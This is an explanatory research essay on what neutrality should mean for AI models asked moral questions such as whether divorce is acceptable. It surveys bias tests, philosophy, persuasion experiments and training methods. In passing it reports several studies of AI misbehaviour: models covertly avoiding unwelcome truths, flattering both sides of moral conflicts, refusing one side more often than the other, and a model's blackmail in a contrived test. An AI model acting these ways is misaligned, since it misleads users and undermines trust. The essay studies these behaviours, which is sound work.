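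China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public, in force since August 2023, require them to uphold "core socialist values" rather than stay neutral. A technical standard from 2024 calls for providers to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and limits how often models may refuse questions they should answer. The official list of core values includes both harmony and freedom, which could support opposite answers about divorce. The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulative systems but contains no general duty of ideological neutrality.

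### How developers test themselves

OpenAI published its main test of political bias in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of the question for each topic, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 then scored each reply from 0 to 1 on five faults:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's slant
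- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- declining to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. They stayed close to neutral on neutral or slightly slanted questions but showed more bias on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a strong liberal slant. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. That share covers all replies, including the many about cooking or code, so it gives little idea of how ChatGPT handles contested questions.

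Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, covering 150 topics. A pair might contain one request for an essay in favour of a Democratic policy and another for an essay in favour of the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model had refused.

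Gemini 2.5 Pro gave even-handed replies to 97% of the prompt pairs, Grok 4 to 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 to 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 94%, GPT-5 to 89% and Llama 4 to 66%. The models did much worse at acknowledging opposing views. Opus 4.1 had the highest score Anthropic highlighted, 46%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 28%. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions and has repeated the test for newer Claude models.

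Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things. An assistant that wrote equally good essays for and against making divorce harder to obtain, but told everyone who asked that divorce is fine, would do well on Anthropic's paired essays. OpenAI's 2025 test would penalise that opinion if it counted as political. The test could also penalise a model for taking a side on request, even though the current Model Spec allows this.

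Critics object that developers choose their own measures of bias. Meta reported in April 2025 that Llama 4 gave replies with a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok. In Anthropic's test seven months later, Llama 4 scored 30 points lower than Grok 4. Both results may be right, because the companies used different prompts and definitions of bias, and possibly different versions of the models. But a customer comparing the two announcements could not tell which measure better predicted the answers its own users would get.

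Using another company's model as the judge helps only a little. Anthropic repeated some of the grading with GPT-5, whose verdicts on even-handedness matched Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But models trained on similar data may have similar standards for balance, so their agreement shows that the grading is consistent but doesn't show that people on both sides would accept it.

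A model's score for following its developer's rules can also improve because the rules have changed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes a broader test of how well models follow the Spec, using prompts that models generated and experts reviewed. Adherence had improved significantly since May 2024. OpenAI attributed most of the gain to better training but acknowledged that some might come from policy changes. Constantin reports that OpenAI now says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version of the Spec.

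The tests from OpenAI and Anthropic treat social issues such as abortion as political disputes. Even the 2025 Model Spec uses a question about law, whether euthanasia should be legal, to illustrate moral questions. Whether divorce is moral is a separate question from whether it should be legal. Almost every country allows divorce, and many people who think it is wrong wouldn't ban it. An assistant could pass a political test on divorce law and still push users towards one view of their own marriages.

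### Which questions models avoid

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to personal morality by testing which questions models prefer to answer. They gave pairs of questions to 20 models from ten providers and told each model to choose one and answer it. Most of the questions came from Quora, in nine categories that included ethical judgment, relationship advice and troubleshooting. A tenth category contained questions based on what the models write about when they are free to choose. With 20 questions per category, each model made 900 choices.

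The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and corrected for a model's tendency to pick whichever question came first or second. Requests for ethical judgments and for product recommendations had strongly negative scores in all 20 models. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically over 600 points, which means the model would choose the first over the second about 97% of the time. Models also preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, so a question about whether it is wrong to leave one's husband combines two kinds of request they tend not to choose.

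Wang and colleagues then looked at features of a larger set of 514 questions, including how likely the user was to find an honest answer unwelcome. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, which means a model would choose it over an otherwise identical question at the reference level only about 14% of the time. Models were more likely to choose questions with a distressed tone, which might partly offset this effect for someone writing about a failing marriage.

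Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy" and suggest that human feedback may have caused it. Flattery earns less approval than it used to, so models may have learned to avoid awkward answers instead. The study can't establish this cause because it had no base models for comparison. Rules against taking a moral stance could also steer models away from ethical questions, since they rule out the most direct reply. The questions were all in English, and the 20 models agreed only moderately on which features each question had. The most capable models in the study were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

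Wang and colleagues measured which question a model chose, not the position it took when it answered an ethical one, so a preference for other questions doesn't show neutrality. Ordinary users don't offer an assistant an easier question to answer instead. Assistants may avoid moral judgments when given an alternative but, without one, be more opinionated about them than about politics, as Pradhan and colleagues found for advice.

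## What should neutrality mean when a user asks whether divorce is acceptable?

Developers and the US government want assistants to be neutral on contested questions, but several very different replies could count as neutral. If a user asks whether divorce is morally acceptable, the assistant could decline to answer, describe the main views, answer in proportion to public opinion, reason from the user's own moral framework, or give a view while noting that many people disagree. Describing the main views is the best default, mainly because one assistant answers millions of people. But it serves some users badly, such as a woman asking whether she may leave a violent husband.

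### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long argued over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. John Rawls wrote in 1993 that neutrality may mean the state does nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", his term for a person's overall view of life and morality. A related standard, neutrality of justification, requires only that the case for a law not depend on one way of life being better than another. Neutrality of effect is much stricter, because it rules out laws that help one way of life gain followers at the expense of others. Will Kymlicka drew this contrast in 1989 and defended neutrality of justification.

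A no-fault divorce law shows the difference between neutral reasons and neutral effects. A government could justify the law by pointing to the cost of court battles, without claiming that breaking marriage vows is acceptable. Those reasons would be neutral, but the law might still make lifelong marriage less common.

Suppose an assistant summarises accurate research on how children fare after a divorce, and readers become more accepting of divorce as a result. If the developer wanted such research included because it is relevant, the justification for including it is neutral, though the effect isn't. Strict neutrality of effect would be a bad goal here. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to change it.

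Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought complete neutrality was impossible because any serious political morality affects which ideals flourish. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) pairs this with Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect can't all hold at once. But Raz also wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) build on that idea in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.

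Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible partly because the ideal rests on values such as tolerance and civility. A moderate position isn't neutral either, since it is still a position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a perfectly neutral system would be hard to recognise, because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or foresee a reply's effects.

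The argument about silence works only against neutrality of effect. Even if an assistant's silence on divorce helps the majority, the developer's reason for it can still be neutral. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this view and allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. For a language model, though, neutral reasons aren't enough, because ordinary training data can make it favor one side without anyone intending it.

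Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single reply: refusing, giving related information without answering, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling a slanted reply as slanted. Three apply to a whole system: treating every user alike, mirroring each user's leanings, and documenting the system's biases. The eighth relies on people having a choice of assistants with different leanings. Treating users alike and mirroring them are close to opposites, so a developer that promises approximate neutrality tells users little unless it explains which kind it means.

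### Declining to answer

An assistant that declined might write the following (this and the other sample replies are invented):

> I don't take positions on moral questions like this one. You may want to talk it over with someone you trust.

Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as safe, clear and fair to all viewpoints, but unhelpful and bad for users' control over what they can learn. The fairness rating seems too generous, because a refusal can imply that the matter is doubtful. If an assistant readily says that remarrying after a spouse's death is fine but refuses to answer about divorce, the user may conclude that something is wrong with divorce. Most Swedes would find that odd. A Nigerian who is certain that divorce is wrong could also object, because the refusal implies that the question is still open.

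An assistant might avoid this implication by declining every moral question, but it would then also have to decline to condemn slavery.

Language models can refuse to argue one side of an issue more often than the other. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of supposedly neutral political texts from language models, counted 2.86 refusals to argue against a position for every refusal to argue for one. An assistant takes a side if it will write the case for easier divorce but not the case against it.

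In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) nevertheless recommend that chatbots decline to answer when an answer requires a moral stance, because chatbots aren't moral agents. Ideally, they add, a chatbot would also give arguments on both sides. They recognise that everyday dilemmas are subtle and that a chatbot may miss one. If a user asks how to tell her children about her divorce, the advice could easily imply a moral judgment she didn't ask for.

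### Describing the main views

A reply that describes the main views might read:

> Many people think divorce is acceptable because nobody should have to stay in a marriage that has failed. Others object to it because they believe marriage vows bind for life, often for religious reasons, or because they worry about the children. Some accept divorce only for serious causes such as violence or adultery. Many people see it as a private decision rather than a moral issue.

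*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach Overton pluralism, one of three ways it defines for a model to reflect people's differing values. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply covers every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

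The definition doesn't settle how large that part must be. Only 4% of Swedes call divorce unacceptable, yet a reply that left the view out would omit what most Indians think. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If a reply has room for *k* positions, the rule guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With room for three positions, a group needs at least a third of the population. The 23% of Americans who object to divorce would be guaranteed a place only if the reply had room for at least five positions, and the 4% of Swedes only if it had room for at least 25. A rule based on population share can therefore exclude a view that a user needs explained, perhaps because her parents hold it.

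Stray and colleagues also propose a test of neutrality based on readers' approval. They first discard any reply if another reply gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. Among the remaining replies, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

The researchers tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues, which included abortion but not divorce. Participants rated replies without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

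| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default replies pleased both sides almost equally, but GPT's balanced replies pleased both sides more, so they count as more neutral on this test. A balanced reply had one short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Balanced replies were the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues.

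On average, balanced replies received about six points less approval than replies that took the reader's own side. On abortion, the gap was 26 points among conservatives, and the researchers think those readers disliked seeing the other side included at all. Questions about marriage might provoke similar reactions. The study covered only Americans and two-sided policy questions, whereas people give at least three different answers about divorce.

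Giving opposing moral views equal space misleads users if some moral claims are true or much better supported than others. An assistant shouldn't give equal space to the view that a wife must stay with a husband who beats her. Yet assistants have hedged on questions that most people would consider settled. When Fisher and colleagues asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several views in 69% of its replies, though the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate. Someone who considers it well established that divorce is permissible could object to balance there too.

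Stray and colleagues answer that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that readers will disapprove of misleading arguments, which should push replies toward accuracy, though they acknowledge that this still needs testing. They also warn that excluding a widely held view could turn the people who hold it against democracy, but they would still exclude incitement to violence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest indicating how much support or certainty each answer has. A simpler defence is that someone can believe there is a true answer about divorce and still not want a software company to decide it for everyone.

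A list of views can also be slanted. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a flowchart that experts designed for judging political neutrality. It classifies the user's request, then applies a standard suited to that type. On questions of value, a reply must be balanced and not steer the user, and appeals to "nuance" don't excuse a one-sided answer. A reply that gave three reasons for accepting divorce and then mentioned that some religious people disagree would presumably fail that standard.

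### Answering in proportion to public opinion

Under what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 100 Americans asked about divorce, the assistant would tell about 45 of them something like this:

> Divorce isn't really a moral question. It's a practical and personal decision.

If a model's answers varied to reflect the range of views in a population, some users would read that divorce is acceptable and others that it is wrong. No single user would get a balanced answer, and a user who asked twice might get opposite verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this kind of pluralism for simulating populations, for instance to test a survey. They note that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, which surely includes advice about a marriage.

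The assistant could instead give every user the percentages of people who accept divorce. That would be accurate, but the user asked whether divorce is acceptable, not what other people think. The figures are more useful for correcting users who misjudge public opinion, such as one in India who believes that everyone now accepts divorce or one in Sweden who fears that everyone will condemn her.

Either version of neutrality depends on how much each country's opinions count. If the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey have equal weight, 19% of people call divorce unacceptable. Weighting the countries by population raises the share to roughly 40%, because India has about two-fifths of their people. Neither figure would seem representative to people in both Sweden and India.

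Using the user's language to choose which public's views to reflect wouldn't solve the problem, because views on divorce vary among countries that share a language. Among Spanish speakers, 7% object to divorce in Spain and 24% in Mexico. English is widely spoken in both Australia, where 7% object, and Nigeria, where 55% do. Language already affects replies in ways users can't easily see. *Clash of Languages* found that models' supposedly neutral texts change with the language of the prompt, and noted that speakers of languages with less training data are the least able to compare versions across languages.

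A developer could define neutrality by opinion in each user's country, if the assistant knew the country. But a woman in a country where most people condemn divorce may be asking because she doubts the majority view, and the number of people who hold it gives her no reason to agree.

### Answering from the user's own moral framework

Suppose the user says that she is a practising Catholic and wants an answer in those terms. The assistant might reply:

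> In Catholic teaching, a valid marriage between two baptised people lasts until one of them dies, so a civil divorce doesn't end it. The Church allows spouses to separate for serious reasons, and a Church tribunal can examine whether the marriage was ever valid.

Sorensen and colleagues call this steerable pluralism, in which a model's reply faithfully reflects a chosen value, culture or school of thought. They argue that a model that can't do this is of little use to people who don't share its values. The experts' flowchart in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* supports their view, since it treats carrying out such a request as neutral and refusing it as a failure of neutrality.

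Steerable pluralism, in which a model answers from a particular set of values, is harder to defend when the user hasn't asked for it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalising a model to an individual's values as steerable pluralism. Fisher and colleagues compare this personalisation to a therapist who repeats a patient's thoughts to stay neutral, but warn that it could reinforce people's biases.

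Adapting to the user can become flattery. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), which examines how models give personal advice, cites a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues in which models tended to affirm both sides of moral conflicts. A husband and wife who disagree could therefore each come away feeling supported.

A defender can reply that applying someone's principles is different from approving of her plans. The sample reply would disappoint a Catholic who hoped to remarry in church, while a flattering assistant would look for a way to tell her she could. Developers could test for flattery by checking how often an assistant tells users that their own principles count against what they want to do.

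Guessing a user's principles is risky even when the assistant isn't flattering the user. In Canada, 15% of Catholics and 16% of Protestants call divorce morally unacceptable. An assistant that inferred an objection to divorce from a remark about going to Mass would be wrong about most Canadian Catholics. Sorensen and colleagues warn about this kind of stereotyping. The assistant can avoid it by asking whether the user wants an answer based on Church teaching, her own convictions, or neither.

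### Giving a view and marking disagreement

An assistant could also take a position openly:

> I think divorce is acceptable when a marriage has broken down, because a promise shouldn't oblige two people to make each other miserable. Many thoughtful people disagree because they believe a vow matters most when it is hard to keep, and you may find that more convincing than I do.

This resembles what Fisher and colleagues call output transparency, since it labels a partial answer as partial. They rate it as useful, clear and good for users' control, but neither safe nor fair to all viewpoints. Its main advantage over balance is that the assistant can say when one moral claim has much better support than another. It is also more candid if the model leans one way, since a balanced reply can hide a lean that still affects the rest of the advice.

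The main objection concerns moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because somebody else said it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) review the philosophical debate in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Few people see a problem with believing a physicist who says matter has more than four phases. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so.

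Philosophers have explained the oddness of moral deference in different ways. Alison Hills and Robert Howell argue that deference limits a person's moral growth. Iskra Fileva argues that it limits what a person can contribute to their moral community, and Roger Crisp considers it unvirtuous. On any of these accounts, a user who simply accepted the assistant's verdict on divorce would lose something even if the verdict were correct.

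Defenders of moral advice reply that people can weigh an adviser's reasons for themselves. If the user reads the argument about broken promises and finds it convincing, she has made up her own mind, even though the argument came from a machine. Some ethicists therefore support artificial moral advisers, such as ones that question users the way Socrates did. This defence assumes that users weigh the reasons, but experiments suggest that many may not.

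### Do users take up an assistant's moral views?

The early experiments used the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. Shortly after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel and colleagues asked it about this dilemma in several wordings and got arguments both for and against the sacrifice. They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans and asked for their own judgement. The analysis covers the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source.

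The advice shifted people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. But the judgements people said they would have made also varied with the advice they had read, so they apparently underestimated its influence.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) removed the reasons from half of the answers. This time, 1,269 participants judged whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. The table shows how many thought it right to push him.

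| Source of the advice | Push, with reasons | Push, no reasons | Don't push, with reasons | Don't push, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| "A moral advisor" | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of more than 40 percentage points, but the reasons had no statistically detectable effect. Because every participant received advice, the figures show the gap between opposite recommendations, not how much either one changed people's views. Most people also have more settled views about divorce than about pushing strangers off bridges.

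Landes and colleagues gave participants advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but found them no more persuasive. In another of the three studies, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less convincing. The researchers conclude that people defer to advice, but not blindly. Finding no difference between good reasons and none doesn't prove that people ignored the reasons, because someone who reads only a verdict may think of her own.

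Other results suggest limits to this influence. Four studies by Myers and Everett, with 2,604 participants in total, found that people are more averse to taking moral advice from AI than from humans. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but it didn't affect every decision, and decisions driven by negative emotions were particularly resistant. Decisions about ending a marriage often involve such emotions.

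Longer conversations can have effects that last for weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot built to reason either from moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. However, the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

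A second experiment with 274 Americans included a group that didn't use a chatbot. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot relied more on rules, and Lyu and colleagues linked this shift to less willingness to vote for any of 11 proposed policies. These included abortion rights and legal euthanasia, although the chatbot's task was only to discuss dilemmas. They found no such link for the other chatbot. An assistant could therefore influence views on divorce without mentioning it, though this experiment didn't test that subject.

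In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to shift people's ratings of how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. On a nine-point scale, ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 about two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 at the follow-up. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics.

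The study had only 53 participants, with an average age of 23. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The unchanged ratings in the control condition are weaker evidence against drift, because they averaged about 5.4 and had little room to move toward the middle.

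Writing aids can influence people who never asked for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions always favoured one side. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Most people who had used an assistant considered its suggestions balanced. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

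*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two follow-up experiments with 2,582 participants, in which attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position and most participants didn't notice its bias. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study's publication in March 2026. Teng and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants influenced people even after an explicit warning. If explicit warnings don't prevent this influence, telling users that many people disagree may not protect them much either.

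None of these experiments asked about divorce, and most used chatbots or writing aids that kept pushing one side. A single opinion presented with the opposing argument might have much less effect. But even a small effect matters when one assistant gives everyone the same view. Friends and relatives change people's minds too, but not all in the same direction. If ten million people asked an assistant about divorce in a year and it changed one mind in 50, it would move 200,000 people toward the same view.

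The direction can also change whenever the developer updates the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that a newer version of ChatGPT gave more weight to consequences than an older one when advising on two well-known dilemmas. If an update made the advice on divorce more permissive, users would have no way of knowing that the assistant had changed.

The risk of shifting so many people's views at once is a good reason for an assistant not to volunteer a verdict when someone asks whether divorce is acceptable in general. The risk matters less when a user has read the main views and asks which one the assistant finds most convincing, because she can compare its answer with the others. But if a user says her husband beats her and asks whether it would be wrong to leave, the assistant should tell her plainly that leaving would not be wrong, even though it would be telling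 millions of people the same thing.

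## Can training produce a chosen kind of neutrality?

Training can make an assistant decline to take a position or describe several positions, and workable tests exist for both, at least on politics. Making a model's answers match the spread of public opinion is harder, because ordinary preference tuning tends to make the match worse. It is uncertain whether neutrality learned from political prompts affects what an assistant tells someone about their own marriage.

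### Choosing the example replies

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies that show the kind of neutrality the developer wants. The model learns to imitate its training examples, so refusals like those in WildChat teach it to decline. A developer who wanted an assistant to set out the main views on divorce would have to supply replies that do so.

Deleting the training examples that take sides may not be enough to make a model neutral. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits that a Google Gemini model had after SFT, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Those two traits came largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the example replies. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did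 not.

If a moral leaning spreads in the same way, a developer could delete every reply that calls divorce acceptable and still pass on the teacher model's permissive view through the remaining replies. Changing the teacher or rewriting its replies would be safer. But Engels and Nanda didn't test moral opinions, and they don't know which features of the data pass on a trait after filtering.

### Keeping raters' disagreement

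When several people rate the same reply, developers often keep only the majority's verdict. If 60% of raters prefer a reply that calls divorce acceptable, the data then show a unanimous preference, and a model that fitted them perfectly would give that answer every time, whatever the value of β. Keeping all the ratings helps little at typical values of β, because preference tuning still leads the model to give the majority's answer almost every time.

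*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five replies that an older model without safety training had written to prompts about gender. Participants scored each reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. Raters of the same reply disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

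The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o mini scored the results, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

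Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it also leaves only one label per reply. The benefit may come from recording how strongly people objected, which a majority vote discards. This would fit their finding that five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than binary ones. Requiring all raters to agree probably did poorly because it left too little data, as only about 15% of the replies, or some 260, would have qualified.

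The models became less toxic, which nearly everyone wants, but the researchers didn't measure neutrality by checking whether the models' answers became more varied or more balanced. On a question about divorce, people would have no shared goal to pursue with the extra ratings.

The same study trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. So a group's judgements can slightly change how a model answers. However, GPT-4o mini scored all the models by its own standard, so a higher score may partly mean that a group's idea of emotional awareness is closer to GPT-4o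 mini's.

Ali and colleagues found that the more inclusive methods also made models safer. The clearest trade-off was between reducing toxicity and improving emotional awareness. Training on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, while training on both goals reduced it by 0.159. A developer who added balance to an assistant's other goals might likewise make less progress on those goals.

### Giving each group a vote

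Separate models for Catholics, secular liberals and other groups would let users choose a perspective, but a single assistant that serves everyone still needs a way to combine those perspectives. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes doing this by vote. A language model writes several candidate replies, a "jury" of reward models, each representing one person, ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

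To make the jurors easy to build, the method describes each reply by a short list of features and each person by a list of weights. To get a person's reward for a reply, it multiplies each feature by that person's weight for it and adds the results. In a demonstration, Freedman used six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire as the features: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

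One of the questions was "Should a married couple be permitted to divorce?" Claude Opus 5 wrote eight answers, and two fresh copies of it rated how strongly each answer upheld or rejected each concern, from +2 to −2. The people were simulated. Freedman set the average weights of several historical groups by hand, so that 21st-century progressives, for example, have 1.2 for care and equality, 0.2 for proportionality, 0 for loyalty, −0.4 for authority and −0.6 for purity. The answer that marriage is a sacrament scores +1 on authority and +2 on purity, so its reward for an average progressive is

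1 × (−0.4) + 2 × (−0.6) = −1.6

The same calculation gives the following rewards for five of the eight answers.

| Answer | Features | 16th-century traditionalist | 21st-century conservative | 21st-century progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, marriage is a sacrament | authority +1, purity +2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | −1.6 |
| Yes, but only for grave fault | proportionality +2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Yes, nobody should be trapped with a cruel spouse | care +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
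| Only in extreme cases, for the children's sake | care +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Yes, freely, because marriage is a private agreement | loyalty −1, authority −1.5, purity −1 | −3.8 | −2.45 | 1.2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average conservative would choose the sacrament answer over the one about cruelty 62% of the time, and the average progressive less than 2% of the time. Freedman inferred each person's weights from such choices. With 20 choices per person across six questions, the estimated reward models correctly ordered 86–91% of pairs of new replies.

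The table also shows a problem with the scores, which are identical for two answers that would give many couples opposite advice. The third answer defends divorce as an escape from cruelty, and the fourth tells unhappy parents to stay together unless there is real danger. Both score +2 on care and 0 on everything else, so no juror could prefer one to the other.

A balanced reply would do badly for a similar reason. If it described every view without endorsing any, it would presumably score 0 on all six concerns, and every juror would give it a reward of 0. All three groups in the table would rank it fifth out of six. Stray and colleagues found that real readers seem to like balance more than these jurors would. A jury could select for balance if balance were one of the features.

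Freedman used the divorce question only to estimate weights, and the juries voted on three other questions, including whether marriage should be a lifelong union of a man and a woman with the husband as head of the household. Juries of 30 from a single century usually picked the same winner under all four voting rules tested, but a jury drawn equally from three centuries did not. Under two rules, it most often chose an answer in which the husband governs his wife as a king governs his realm. Under the other two, including the Borda count, which ordinary preference tuning implicitly follows, it most often chose a milder answer in which he has the final word but listens first.

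Freedman acknowledges that the single-century results largely follow from the weights she chose. The useful finding is that the voting rule can decide the answer when jurors disagree. Developers can see and debate that rule here, but not in an ordinary reward model. Any rule still produces one winner, so if 70% of jurors favoured the answer about cruelty, every user could get that answer.

A jury also has to keep up with opinion, which can change as quickly as Kenyans' views of divorce did. Freedman suggests regularly recruiting new raters and dropping the oldest. Freedman proves that the error from out-of-date jurors is then at most (ω − 1)δ/2, where ω is the number of recruitment rounds kept and δ is the most that opinion can move between rounds. With five rounds, jurors are on average two rounds old, so the error is at most 2δ.

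### One balanced reply or many different ones

A training method that preserves variety seems a natural choice for questions with several defensible answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* using MoReBench, a collection of moral problems with human-written scoring criteria. One part consists of real-world dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a given philosophical theory. A reply earns points for meeting good criteria, such as considering everyone affected, and loses points for meeting bad ones. GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge throughout training, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate its scoring. The small model's decisions matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the dilemmas and 69% of the time on the theory problems.

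They compared four methods that maximise reward with one, called FlowRL, that tries to produce replies in proportion to

exp(β · r(x, y))

where r(x, y) is again the reward. This is nearly the formula that describes ideal preference tuning, except that there is no reference model and a larger β now means more concentrated answers. If two replies differ in reward by 0.405, FlowRL's target is 60/40 at β = 1 and 98/2 at β = 10. A "diversity-seeking" method can therefore also turn a mild preference into near-certainty.

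The table shows scores averaged over eight replies, with a maximum of 1. GRPO and DAPO both maximise reward by comparing several replies to the same prompt.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B, dilemmas | Llama 3.1 8B, dilemmas | Qwen 2.5 7B, theories | Llama 3.1 8B, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
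| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DAPO did best in every column, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment doesn't inherently need methods that preserve diversity. They also plotted high-scoring replies to six problems by meaning and found that replies to moral problems clustered more tightly than solutions to mathematics problems. But GRPO and DAPO, which both maximise reward, differed from each other more than FlowRL differed from DAPO, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two families of methods in general.

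The result is still useful for one kind of neutrality. An assistant that describes the main views on divorce doesn't need to vary its replies, because each reply already covers those views. If the scoring criteria reward a fair account of each view, a method that settles on one excellent answer is what the developer wants. The experiment doesn't show whether training can make an assistant answer in proportion to public opinion, because the reward depended only on the quality of each reply, not on how the replies differed.

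### Training on a written statement of values

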